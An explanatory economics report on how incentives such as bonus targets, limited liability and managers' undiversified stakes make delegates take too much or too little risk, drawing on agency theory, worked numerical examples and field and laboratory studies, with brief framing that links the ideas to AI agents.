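# How Incentives Make Delegates Too Timid or Too Reckless, from Managers and Doctors to AI Agents

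## How incentives change a delegate's willingness to take risks

An agency relationship exists whenever one person decides on behalf of another. Fund managers invest other people's savings, doctors choose treatments for their patients, and executives run companies that shareholders own. Economists study these relationships because the person who decides usually has different things to gain and lose than the person who lives with the result. Much of their work concerns effort, since someone working for others may not try very hard. The same mismatch may also lead the decision-maker to take more or less risk than the other person would have.

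Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, gave the problem an early mathematical form and thought that examples of it were universal, from employer and employee to the state and the governed. A delegate makes decisions for a principal, which can be a person or a group. Economists call the delegate an "agent", but that word now also refers to AI systems that act for a user with little supervision, so this report uses "delegate" to avoid confusion.

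A principal who could watch everything the delegate did could make the fee depend on the act itself and so force whichever act seemed best. Usually this is impossible, and the fee can depend only on results. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, calls this difficulty hidden action. The principal cannot observe what the delegate does, and the outcome depends partly on the delegate and partly on luck. Without luck, the principal could infer the act from the outcome. A patient cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible, and cannot tell from a recovery or a relapse either. Arrow also describes hidden information, where the principal may see the action but does not know what the delegate knew when choosing it. Decisions about risk often involve both problems.

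### Risk attitude

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of 0 or 20 has an expected value of 10. Someone who is indifferent between that gamble and a sure 10 is risk-neutral, someone who prefers the sure 10 is risk-averse, and someone who prefers the gamble is risk-seeking.

Economists usually represent these attitudes with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person prefers it. In the standard theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, a person should choose the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the utility of an amount is its square root. The sure 10 then has utility 3.16, while the gamble has half the square root of 20, or 2.24. This person therefore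 values the gamble the same as a sure 5. The utility curve flattens as amounts grow, so going from 10 up to 20 adds less utility than going from 10 down to 0 takes away. A curve that steepens gives the opposite preference, and a straight line gives risk neutrality. Daniel Bernoulli had the basic idea in 1738, when he argued that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

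The curvature of a person's utility function only partly explains why they avoid risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate more than a single cup, while the other enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Standard theory has to represent both with the same flattening curve. It also implausibly implies that someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, accept that the model has produced important insights but urge economists to develop alternatives.

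These problems matter less for delegates than one might expect, because a principal mostly cares which risks the delegate takes or refuses. Curvature is a convenient way to keep track of that.

### The attitude that pay induces

In Ross's model, the delegate receives a fee f(w) when the outcome is w, and the principal keeps the rest, w − f(w). The delegate chooses the act with the highest expected value of G(f(w)), where G is the delegate's utility from money. The principal wants the act with the highest expected value of U(w − f(w)), where U is the principal's utility function. The outcome matters to the delegate only through its effect on the fee.

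The delegate's choices therefore show an attitude towards w that may differ from the delegate's own attitude towards money. This is the induced risk attitude. "Pay" has to be read broadly for the definition to work, so that f also covers penalties, lawsuits and effects on the delegate's career. Where f is smooth, calculus separates the two ingredients. The curvature of G(f(w)) with respect to w is

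G″(f) · (f′)² + G′(f) · f″

The first term comes from the delegate's own attitude to risk, G″, and the second comes from the curvature of the pay schedule, f″. The first term is zero for a risk-neutral delegate, but a curved pay schedule will still make that delegate behave exactly like a risk-averse or risk-seeking person.

A pay schedule that flattens at the top, such as a capped share of profits, will make a delegate lean towards safety. Better outcomes above the cap add nothing to pay, while worse outcomes below it still reduce pay, so a wider spread of outcomes around the cap can only hurt the delegate. A schedule that flattens at the bottom will make the delegate lean towards risk, because worse outcomes past a certain point no longer reduce pay, while good outcomes still increase it. However, this option-like pay need not increase risk-taking once the delegate's own risk aversion is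 taken into account.

An example with three delegates shows how much incentives can affect risk-taking. All three are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected pay, and they choose among the same options: a sure 10, a gamble with a 50% chance of 24 and otherwise 0, and a long shot with a 30% chance of 20 and otherwise 0. The first delegate earns a commission of a tenth of the outcome. The second has a low target and receives a bonus of 1 if the outcome reaches 10. The third has a high target and receives the same bonus if the outcome reaches 20.

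| | Sure 10 | Even gamble (0 or 24) | Long shot (30% chance of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Expected pay on commission | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected pay with the low target | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected pay with the high target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The delegate on commission takes the even gamble, which has the best expected outcome. The delegate with the low target takes the sure 10 because it guarantees the bonus, while the gamble would lose it half the time. The delegate with the high target takes the even gamble because the sure 10 would earn them nothing.

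The high target and the commission lead to the same choice when the even gamble is available, but to different choices when it is removed. The delegate on commission then takes the sure 10. The delegate with the high target takes the long shot, which is worth only 6 on average, because it offers a 30% chance of the bonus and the sure 10 offers none. A bad incentive can therefore produce a good choice, and the principal might not discover the problem until the options change.

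Both bonus schedules are flat except for a single step up at the target. If the safe option reaches the target, the delegate takes it to protect the bonus, but if it falls short, the delegate has nothing to lose by gambling. Lowering the sure payment from 10 to 9 is therefore enough to make the delegate with the low target switch to the even gamble.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to schedules in roughly this way. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices*, ran a laboratory experiment on the bonus rules that regulators introduced after the 2008–9 financial crisis. A cap on bonuses could lead participants to take less risk, as a schedule with a flat top should. The effect weakened or disappeared when the bonus also required a high performance target. This fits the example too, because a high target adds a flat stretch at the bottom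 of the schedule.

Field evidence is harder to interpret. Bienz, Bonelli and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes, Risk Taking and Incentives*, obtained the actual bonus contracts of 37 fund managers at four Norwegian firms and could calculate where each manager stood during the year. Managers who had earned no bonus by midyear tried to raise their returns, and finished with worse results than if they had changed nothing. One would expect this of managers below a bonus threshold. But the sample is small, and worse results alone don't prove that the managers took more risk. This kind of incentive is common, since most hedge fund managers earn a base fee plus an incentive fee if performance passes a threshold, according to *Bad Bets and Incentives for Risk-Taking*.

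Jensen (2003) concludes that companies should remove every kink, jump and target from pay and promotion, so that rewards follow a straight line like the commission in the example. This is enough to keep incentives from distorting risk-taking if the delegate and the principal are both risk-neutral, but it is less clear that it is enough if either is not.

### Tastes, beliefs and effort

A delegate can also depart from the principal's wishes for reasons unrelated to the bend in the pay schedule, which need different remedies.

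One reason is the delegate's own attitude to risk. For a delegate on commission with the square-root utility from earlier, the sure 10 pays 1, with utility 1, and the even gamble pays 2.4 half the time, with an expected utility of 0.77. The delegate therefore chooses the sure 10, even though the pay schedule is straight. To change that choice, the principal would have to bend the schedule to offset the delegate's attitude to risk, or hire someone bolder. Ross showed that a perfect offset requires the delegate's utility from the fee to be a rising straight-line function of the principal's utility from the remainder, so that the two rank all risky acts identically. But a fee that does this and also shares the risk efficiently exists only for a limited family of utility functions.

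Different beliefs can also lead a delegate to choose differently than the principal would. A delegate on commission who thinks the chance of winning 24 is 35%, not 50%, values the gamble at 8.4 and takes the sure 10. The break-even probability is about 42%, so a modest disagreement is enough to change the choice. The delegate may be trying to do exactly what the principal wants, and if the delegate's estimate is the wrong one, the remedy is better information. Ross ruled this out by assuming that both parties hold the same beliefs, while admitting that superior information is often the whole reason for having a delegate.

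Arrow calls effort the most typical hidden action. More effort raises the probability of exceeding any given outcome, so a principal with any attitude to risk would want more of it if it were free. But principals can reasonably disagree about whether the even gamble is better than the sure 10, because the gamble gives a better outcome if it wins and a worse one if it fails. Ross's model includes the limiting case in which one act gives the best outcome whatever happens, so everyone agrees on it and attitudes to risk are irrelevant.

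Effort and risk are hard to separate in practice, because the usual way to motivate effort is to tie pay to outcomes, which exposes the delegate to luck. Arrow points out that the problem would be trivial if the delegate were risk-neutral. The principal would take a fixed sum and leave the delegate the rest, as a landlord does by charging a fixed rent. The delegate would then bear the full consequences of both laziness and bad gambles. This arrangement fails when the risks are large compared with the delegate's wealth. A poor tenant cannot absorb a failed harvest, and the president of a large corporation cannot cover its losses. Real contracts therefore split the outcome between principal and delegate, which can induce an attitude to risk that nobody intended. Flor, Frimor and Munk (2011) describe a manager's "induced aversion" to risky investments in this setting, where the same pay has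 to motivate both effort and investment. Reducing the delegate's exposure to outcomes can also reduce effort. Harris and colleagues found some evidence that a bonus cap discouraged participants from searching for better projects.

### Timid and reckless

A delegate is timid when refusing risks that the informed principal would want taken, and reckless when taking risks that the informed principal would want refused. The informed principal is the actual principal, with the same aims and attitude to risk, supplied with everything the delegate knew at the time. (Which attitude a delegate owes a principal is itself in dispute.)

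The same choice can therefore be right for one principal and wrong for another. If the principal is risk-neutral, the delegate with the low target is timid, since taking the sure 10 gives up 2 in expected outcome. If the principal has square-root utility, the even gamble is worth as much as a sure 6, so the delegate with the low target has chosen well and the delegate on commission is reckless.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, shows that a manager who wants only to maximise profit may reject projects that look better than the status quo. The paper starts from a familiar complaint that American managers are too cautious. It cites an observation in the *Harvard Business Review* that some companies demanded pretax returns of 30% or more from new projects while earning less than 20% on existing ones. Suppose current policy is worth 100 and new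 policies are worth 90 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The staff's estimates of any new policy have errors with the same standard deviation, so an estimate of 108 is probably partly luck. Because the variances are equal, the best guess is halfway between the estimate and the average, at 99, and the manager should refuse. The estimate has to reach 110 before the new policy is worth adopting. Refusing a policy estimated at 108 to keep one worth 100 looks timid to an outsider, but an informed principal would have done the same.

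Outcomes are an equally poor guide. The even gamble, which is the best choice for a risk-neutral principal, returns 0 half the time, and the long shot returns 0 in 70% of cases. If a principal thought the delegate was equally likely to have taken either and then sees a 0, they should raise the probability of the long shot only from 50% to 58%. Rasmusen finds that most adopted projects disappoint even under the optimal rule. Bienz and colleagues therefore argue that studies of risk-taking must look at the incentives at the time of the investment, not only at how it turned out.

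A longer record of outcomes helps the principal detect bad choices. Arrow describes a scheme, due to Roy Radner, in which the principal keeps a running total of outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if it ever falls below a set boundary. With the right boundary, a delegate who acts as agreed will rarely suffer the penalty, while one who keeps shirking eventually will. The principal can also compare delegates who face the same luck. A delegate who repeatedly took the long shot would stand out by averaging 6 while others averaged 12. But the principal has to know what a good choice yields on average, which makes timidity harder to detect than recklessness. The delegate with the low target delivers 10 every time, which looks fine unless the principal learns that the gamble was available.

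## Limited liability and the shifting of losses onto others

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If the company fails while it owes money, its lenders absorb the rest of the loss. Capping a decision-maker's losses in this way encourages risk-taking, as does pay that stops falling once results are bad enough. Such caps also arise outside company law. Fund managers who share in profits but not in losses have one by contract. Judgment-proof injurers have one because they own too little to pay for the harm they cause. An AI agent may have one if the worst its operator can do is stop it.

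In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked why nobody runs a large corporation by putting in a tiny stake and borrowing the rest. They answered that lenders will not give $100 million to a firm whose owner has invested $10,000, because that owner would look for investments that pay enormously if they succeed, even if success is very unlikely. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own possible loss is very small.

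### Why the owners of an indebted firm gain from risk

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 80, due when its only project pays out, and everyone is risk-neutral. The owners can choose a safe project that pays 100 or a risky one that pays either 160 or 20 with equal probability. The creditors are paid first, up to 80, and the owners keep the rest.

| | Safe project | Risky project succeeds | Risky project fails | Risky project on average |
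|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 100 | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Creditors receive | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Owners receive | 20 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The risky project is worth 10 less than the safe one, but the owners prefer it because it doubles their average payoff, while the creditors' average payoff falls by 30. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, the owners' gain equals the amount transferred from the creditors (30 here) minus the fall in the value of the whole firm (10). Owners will therefore accept a less valuable project whenever the transfer is larger than the loss of value. Economists call it risk shifting when someone chooses a riskier course because others bear part of the possible losses.

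The owners' choice depends on the size of the debt. If the firm owed only 30, the owners would get 70 from the safe project and 65 on average from the risky one, so they would choose the safe one, as they would with no debt. They switch to the risky project once the debt exceeds 40, the level at which both projects give them 60. Their induced risk attitude changes with the debt, even though they care only about expected money throughout.

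Economists often describe the owners' shares as a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price on a certain date. The holder buys if the thing is worth more than the price, and otherwise lets the option lapse. Owners of an indebted firm can in effect buy it back from the creditors by repaying the debt of 80, or walk away if the firm is worth less than 80. If the firm is worth V and owes D, the owners receive V − D or 0, whichever is larger, and the creditors receive V or D, whichever is smaller.

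An option becomes more valuable as the spread of possible outcomes widens, because the holder benefits from very good outcomes and can ignore very bad ones. Risk shifting can therefore pay even when it destroys no value. A project that pays 180 or 20 at even odds has the same average as the safe project, but it gives the owners 50 on average instead of 20, entirely at the creditors' expense. However, the spread matters only if it reaches below the amount of the debt. A project that pays 110 or 90 gives the owners an average of 20, exactly like the safe one, because the creditors get their 80 either way. This is why researchers look for risk shifting mostly in firms that are close to failure. (Jensen and Meckling used the option formula only for intuition. It takes the firm's value as given, whereas in their argument debt affects which projects the firm picks and therefore what it is worth.)

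Whether the choice is reckless depends on who the principal is. A manager who takes the risky project serves the shareholders at the creditors' expense. But Jensen and Meckling noted that if creditors can dismiss the managers in a bankruptcy, managers with good jobs may avoid risks that could lead to bankruptcy, even when the shareholders would gain from them.

### Who bears the cost

Lenders may well anticipate this problem. Suppose they compete, charge no interest, and pay the owner whatever a promise to repay 80 is worth to them. If they trust the owner to take the safe project, they pay 80. An owner who then switches to the risky project has that 80 plus an average of 40 from the project, or 120 in total, compared with 100 under the safe project. But lenders who expect the switch will pay only 50, which leaves the owner with an average of 90. The owner then bears the lost value of 10,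 and the lenders lose nothing on average.

An owner in this position would gladly give up the freedom to choose if the guarantee cost less than 10. If an outside audit costing 4 can rule out the risky project, the owner ends up with 96. If the lenders can instead enforce a ban on it at a cost of 2, they will pay 78 for the promise, and the owner ends up with 98. Jensen and Meckling call the owner's spending on guarantees "bonding" and the lenders' spending on enforcement "monitoring". They argue that the owner will pick whichever is cheaper, since the owner ultimately pays for either one.

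This argument holds only if lenders foresee the switch and can still adjust their price. Pricing does not protect a lender who agreed to terms years earlier, when the firm was healthy and the danger seemed remote, or a bystander who suffers an accident and never had a chance to set a price.

### Debt overhang

Debt can also lead owners to turn down good projects. Suppose the firm still owes 80, but its assets will be worth only 50. A new project would cost the owners 20 and return a certain 35, a profit of 15. The firm's assets would then be worth 85, and the creditors would take 80. The owners would put in 20 and get back 5, so they refuse, even though the creditors would gain 30.

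This is debt overhang, an idea Jensen and Meckling credit to the economist Stewart Myers. It makes owners unwilling to put money in. The return on the project is certain, so their reluctance has nothing to do with risk, though from outside it can look like timidity. Overhang also differs from risk shifting, which makes owners prefer projects with a wider spread of outcomes. A researcher who finds that distressed firms cut back on risky projects therefore has to check whether they cut back on safe ones too.

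The remedies differ too. Creditors can fix the overhang in this example by reducing the debt to 60. The owners then get 25 for the 20 they put in, and the creditors get 60 instead of 50. In the earlier risk-shifting example, the creditors would have to reduce the debt below 40 to change the owners' choice, so they would do better to accept the gamble, which pays them 50 on average.

### What holds owners back

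Real owners usually have something to lose if their firm defaults, whereas the firm in these examples has one project and no future. Suppose the firm in the first example would earn future profits worth 50 to its owners if it survived, and nothing if it defaulted. The safe project would then give the owners 70, and the risky one an even chance of 130 or nothing, which averages 65. The owners would choose the safe project whenever future profits were worth more than 40.

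But a firm close to bankruptcy often has poor prospects, so this restraint may be weakest in the firms with the most reason to gamble. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, tell how Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, kept the company going for another week by gambling its last $5,000 in Las Vegas, though most of that money arguably belonged to its creditors already.

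Owners who expect to borrow again have a further reason for restraint. Jensen and Meckling, quoted in Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2015), accept that a reputation for exploiting lenders would worsen the terms of later loans. In the example, breaking the promise to take the safe project gains the owner 20 once, but if lenders assume the worst from then on, the owner loses 10 on every later loan. Leaving aside discounting, an owner who expects to take more than two later loans does better by keeping the promise.

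Lenders can also write covenants, conditions the borrower must meet for as long as the loan lasts. Covenants commonly restrict dividends, further borrowing and the amount of working capital. To rule out risk shifting completely, covenants would have to cover most of what the firm does, and Jensen and Meckling thought the creditors would then practically be managing the firm themselves.

Creditors with that much control could also make the firm timid. If they are owed 80, they would prefer a project that pays a certain 80 to one that pays 200 or 70 with equal probability, because they would receive 80 from the first and an average of 75 from the second. The firm would then earn 80 instead of an average of 135.

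### Distressed firms

Field studies disagree about whether owners and managers act on the incentive. Eisdorfer (2008) found indirect evidence that they do. Uncertainty normally gives a firm a reason to postpone an investment, since waiting may show whether it will be profitable. But Eisdorfer found that distressed firms invested more when volatility was greater, as one would expect if their owners valued the risk. Chen and Duchin object that studies like this one judge risk from how much cash flows varied afterwards, which may reflect events that nobody chose.

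The oil and gas industry allows a more direct test of risk shifting, because companies must report their spending on exploratory wells, which look for new fields or reservoirs, separately from their spending on development wells in proven areas. Gilje (2016), a summary of the finished paper, uses these reports for 184 American firms. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells. But exploration could also pay extremely well, and drilling a well takes a few months at most. If risk shifting were common, it should therefore appear in this industry, where a struggling firm could hope that one big discovery would save it in time.

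Gilje found the opposite. Firms spent an average of 32% of their investment on the risky category. In years when a firm's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, this share was about 7 percentage points lower, or 21.6% of the average. The share also fell in the years before firms went bankrupt, though only 16 firms did.

Causation may run the other way, since a firm that plans to avoid risk can safely borrow more. Gilje therefore used the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008, which markets had not foreseen. In January 2008 traders expected oil to cost about $94 a barrel in December, but it cost $41. Firms with similar debts before each collapse suffered differently, depending on their mix of oil and gas. According to the 2015 version, the estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit firms and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. Relative to the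 comparison group, the harder-hit firms then reduced the risky share of their investment by 75.3% of its average level.

Debt overhang does not easily explain this result, because total investment afterwards was similar in both groups. The reduction was most common in firms with bank loans, debts due soon and strict financial covenants. None of the covenants mentioned exploration, but they may have given banks indirect influence over it. Gilje could not assign covenants at random, so this explanation is only plausible. The study measures how much firms explored but not whether the wells they gave up were worth drilling, so some of these firms may have become too cautious.

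Other research also found little risk shifting. Gilje cites Andrade and Kaplan (1998), who found no unusually risky investments among 31 distressed firms, and Rauh (2009), who found that companies' pension funds took less risk as the companies' finances got worse.

Lenders can easily see drilling, however, so a firm might gamble somewhere less obvious. Chen and Duchin (2024), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*, studied how oil companies invested their financial reserves after the oil price fell in 2014. Firms often report these reserves as cash, but the reserves can include shares, corporate bonds and mortgage-backed securities. In the paper's 2019 version, which covers 122 firms, those with high short-term liabilities raised the risky share of their financial assets from 21% in 2013 to 33% in 2016. The increase was larger in firms with few physical assets to use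 as collateral, where the risky share rose from 27% to 46%. Firms that had not hedged against the oil price showed a similar rise.

The same firms did not explore more, which agrees with Gilje's findings. But the results seem to conflict on short-term debt, which was associated with less risk in Gilje's study and more in this one. Chen and Duchin suggest an explanation that fits both. Covenants usually restrict physical investment and payments to shareholders but not financial investments, so owners who want risk will take it there. Risky financial assets remained a small share of these firms' total assets, though, rising from 2.2% to 4.8%, and a company that drills fewer speculative wells and buys some corporate bonds may be safer overall.

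Risk shifting may also depend on how distressed a firm is. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied American industrial firms struck by hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms moved investment into high-risk, low-value business segments, as the theory predicts. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had broken their covenants and their creditors had gained control. If this pattern is general, a study that compares healthy firms with those close to bankruptcy could miss risk shifting by moderately distressed firms.

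These studies suggest that the incentive exists but that lenders often keep owners from acting on it. Finding less risk near bankruptcy is consistent with the theory, which describes what owners want when nobody stops them. But it means that a firm's debt alone is not enough to predict how the firm will behave.

### Bankers with less to lose

Debt changes many things about a firm at once. A series of nineteenth-century laws is more informative because it came close to changing only the personal liability of the person in charge. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when states were changing the law on married couples' property. The new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose if the bank failed than one who had married before it.

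Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for bankers whose liability fell the most. Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that firms invested more as a result, so the extra risk does not seem to have benefited the wider economy much.

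This is probably the clearest field evidence that limited liability makes delegates reckless. Bankers who married later may have differed from the others in age or other ways, but such differences would not easily explain why the effect grew with the reduction in liability. The fraudulent loans and late admissions of loss also matter, because no informed depositor, however tolerant of risk, would have wanted them. The evidence is limited to small banks under nineteenth-century rules.

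### Experiments on risking other people's money

In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds, decide who bears the losses and observe choices directly. In *Responsibility and Limited Liability in Decision Making for Others*, Füllbrunn and Luhan (2019) gave participants 9 euros and asked how much they wanted to invest. The investment had a one-third chance of returning the stake plus a profit of 2.5 times the stake, and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake. The average gain was about 17 cents per euro invested, so a risk-neutral person would invest all 9 euros.

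Participants invested an average of 4.53 euros for themselves. When they chose for six anonymous clients and had no stake in the result, they invested 3.87 euros for each client, so responsibility for others alone made them slightly more cautious. In other sessions, the decision-maker received 5% of the clients' profits and bore none of their losses. Average investment there was 6.85 euros, 77% more than when the decision-maker had no stake.

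The chance to earn something does not explain the higher figure, because participants in the same sessions invested only about 4.5 euros when they shared gains and losses equally with their clients. A wish to please the clients does not explain it either, because decision-makers with limited liability invested 1.57 euros more than they thought other people would invest for themselves.

The extra risk was not always reckless. With the 5% fee, clients' expected earnings were 9.86 euros, compared with 9.65 when the decision-maker had no stake. A risk-neutral client would have welcomed the incentive because it made decision-makers less timid. Füllbrunn and Luhan then raised the fee to 50%, which meant that clients lost an average of 25 cents for every euro invested. No risk-neutral or risk-averse client would want any money invested on those terms. Decision-makers still invested 6.03 euros, which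 was clearly reckless and reduced clients' expected earnings to 7.49 euros. Field researchers can rarely be so sure that a risk was reckless, because they do not know the odds that the decision-maker faced.

The participants were mostly undergraduates, but the result does not seem limited to students. *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) used a large and varied sample and offered incentives such as bonuses and pay based on relative performance. People responded to these incentives with little apparent concern for those whose money they were risking, although the response was weaker in people with certain personality traits.

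These experiments leave out most of what restrains real firms. Participants cannot go bankrupt, lose future business or break a covenant, and their clients never learn who made the decision. Gilje mentions an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues (2014) in which risk shifting weakened once participants had a reputation to protect and an audience. The laboratory results therefore show how people respond to limited liability when little else restrains them, and the oil companies show how strong other restraints can be.

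*Compensation schemes, liquidity provision, and asset prices* (Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot, 2017) tested in another experiment whether investors protect themselves when they entrust money to traders, who then buy and sell an asset. Investors handed over more money when traders had limited liability, and price bubbles were larger. Investors should have handed over less, because traders who do not bear the losses if the asset's price falls should value it more highly than the investors do. Jensen and Meckling's lenders similarly pay less for a promise they do not trust. If real lenders make the same mistake as these investors, they will bear much of the cost of risk shifting, and owners will have less reason to offer guarantees against it.

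## Undiversified managers and the quiet life

Many shareholders spread their savings across many companies, while managers usually work for only one. If that company fails, its managers may lose their salary, their reputation and much of their wealth at once, and their knowledge of how the company works may be worth little elsewhere. Managers therefore have reason to refuse risks that their shareholders would welcome.

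Some risks, such as a recession, hit nearly every company at once. Others, such as a failed drug trial or a lost lawsuit, affect one company, and economists call these idiosyncratic. A shareholder with many holdings can largely ignore idiosyncratic risks, because one company's bad luck tends to be offset by another's good luck. Managers lack this protection, and top executives cannot insure the wealth they hold in their own company because they are not allowed to bet against its shares, as Panousi and Papanikolaou (2011) point out in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*.

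### A worthwhile project that the manager refuses

Suppose a firm is worth $100 million and can start a project that will leave it worth either $170 million or $40 million, with equal probability. The average is $105 million, so the project adds $5 million on average. The manager has the square-root utility function from the first section and a fortune of $100,000, all in the firm's shares. With wealth measured in thousands of dollars, the project gives the manager an expected utility of 9.68, compared with 10 for leaving things as they are. The manager refuses, because the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain $93,700.

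A shareholder with the same fortune and utility function has put 1 into each of 100 such firms. If one firm starts the project, the shareholder ends up with 100.7 or 99.4, and expected utility rises slightly above 10. If all 100 firms start similar projects and the outcomes are independent, the shareholder's wealth averages 105, with only about a 1% chance of losing more than a tenth of it. The shareholder therefore wants every firm to go ahead. The two dislike risk equally, so the manager refuses entirely because of having everything in one firm. The same manager would accept the project if the firm's shares made up less than about 47% of the fortune.

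The risk of losing the job can also make a manager refuse a good project. Suppose the manager has only 30% of the fortune in the firm, so the project will add 21 or subtract 18, an average gain of 1.5. If failure also means dismissal, and the job is worth more than 3 to the manager, then the average loss from dismissal is more than 1.5 and even a risk-neutral manager will refuse. Like a bonus target, the threat of dismissal means that the manager's pay doesn't change in proportion to results.

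The manager in this example is too timid for the firm's shareholders because they are diversified. A family with its whole fortune in the firm might also have refused the project.

Shareholders in an indebted firm want to gamble with the lenders' money, but the manager's fears work against this. Parrino, Poteshman and Weisbach modeled this conflict in *Measuring Investment Distortions When Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects* and fitted the model to data from public firms. In the model, managers paid in shares still preferred safe projects. This may be another reason the indebted oil companies in Gilje's study explored less.

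### Mergers and managers' shareholdings

It is hard to explain how shareholders benefit from conglomerate mergers, which join companies in unrelated businesses. Merging an ice-cream maker with an umbrella maker may steady profits, but shareholders can get the same result by buying shares in both. Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, proposed that such mergers are common because managers use them to reduce "employment risk", the danger of losing a job or a professional reputation, which managers can hardly diversify in any other way. On this view, the merger is a perk for managers that shareholders pay for. Amihud and Lev ran two tests, and the results of both were consistent with this explanation.

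Many later writers cite the paper as evidence that managers will diversify their companies unless large shareholders watch them closely. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998) re-examined the paper's assumptions and method in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*. One difficulty is that companies with a dominant shareholder differ from others in many ways, so a link between ownership and mergers does not by itself show what motivated the managers.

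Panousi and Papanikolaou looked at investment instead. In their model, a manager who owns a share λ of the firm chooses how much to invest in a risky project with diminishing returns. The manager picks

K = (μ / (2R + λAσ²))²

where μ is the project's average productivity, R is what a unit of safe savings grows to, A is the manager's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the firm's own luck. Diversified shareholders don't mind that variance, so they would want (μ / 2R)². With μ = 20 and R = 1, they want an investment of 100. If λAσ² is 0.5, the manager invests 64. If the variance then doubles, the manager invests only 44, and doubling the manager's stake has the same effect. But a smaller stake would also reduce the manager's effort.

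Panousi and Papanikolaou tested this on listed American firms from 1970 to 2005, with data on managers' shareholdings starting in 1986. They measured each firm's idiosyncratic risk by how much its share price moved after removing market and industry movements. In the fifth of firms where managers owned the most (a median of 17.4%), a typical rise in this risk was associated with a fall in yearly investment of 1.5 to 2% of the capital stock, from an average of 12%. In the fifth where managers owned the least (0.06%), the fall was at most 0.4% and could have been due to chance. During the financial crisis of 2008–9, firms with high managerial ownership cut investment by 8% of their capital, compared with 2% at firms whose shareholders were more diversified.

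Firms whose managers own a large stake tend to be smaller and find it harder to raise money, which could also make them cut back when the future looks uncertain. But the difference remained when Panousi and Papanikolaou compared firms of similar size and financial constraints. It disappeared where institutions such as pension funds owned much of the firm, perhaps because they monitor managers more closely, and it was weaker where executives held stock options. These results make managers' exposure a good explanation of the pattern. However, the shareholdings were not assigned at random, and the data do not show whether the investments firms gave up were good ones.

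### Firms that discovered a carcinogen

A better test would suddenly raise the danger to a firm without changing much else. Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found such a test in additions to the American government's list of carcinogens. When a chemical is added, firms that have already exposed their workers to it may face lawsuits and compensation claims years later. In the extreme case, asbestos, such claims bankrupted at least 85 firms. But a new listing costs firms little at first, because workers can usually claim only once they fall ill. Gormley and Matsa could therefore study a rise in future risk that left current cash flow almost unchanged.

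They followed 2,209 firms affected by 121 chemicals, using a workplace survey from the early 1980s to identify which industries used each one. The affected firms had looked much like others beforehand, but afterwards they grew about 10% larger than unaffected firms. At least half of this growth came from acquisitions, often of large, unrelated businesses that produced a lot of cash. In Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* (2017), Matsa compares these firms to the tobacco companies that bought food companies as the legal dangers of smoking became clearer. Firms at high risk of bankruptcy increased their assets by 38%, while those at low risk did not grow at all.

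Such purchases might be good for shareholders, since a profitable subsidiary could help a firm avoid an expensive bankruptcy. Gormley and Matsa give several reasons to doubt that this was the whole motive. The exposed firms paid takeover premiums 13.7 percentage points higher than similar buyers did, and their share prices did 1.3 percentage points worse when they announced the deals. Managers who expanded their firms a lot were less likely to lose their jobs later. The exposed firms grew more where senior managers owned more of the firm and where outside shareholders had less power over those managers. Firms with strong outside control did not grow and paid more cash to their shareholders instead.

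Whether that cash payment was the better decision depends on whose interests count. A firm can't use money it has already paid out to compensate workers who fall ill, so shareholders who take the cash early may leave some of the loss with the workers, as owners do when they shift risk onto lenders. A manager who buys a healthy business to protect their own job may also protect those workers. The acquisitions were probably timid from the shareholders' point of view, but a worker with a future claim might have approved of them.

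### Avoiding effort or avoiding variance

Managers may also pass up good opportunities because pursuing them would be unpleasant. Closing a factory means confronting a union and dismissing people, and opening one means months of planning and perhaps a quarrel between departments. Economists call the wish to avoid such unpleasantness a preference for the quiet life. The phrase comes from John Hicks, who suggested in 1935 that a quiet life was the best of all monopoly profits. Hicks was writing about firms without competitors, but a manager whom shareholders cannot easily remove is similarly protected.

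A manager who wants a quiet life avoids effort and conflict, while a risk-averse manager avoids variance. They often behave alike and differ only in certain decisions.

| Decision | Manager who avoids effort and conflict | Manager who avoids variance |
|---|---|---|
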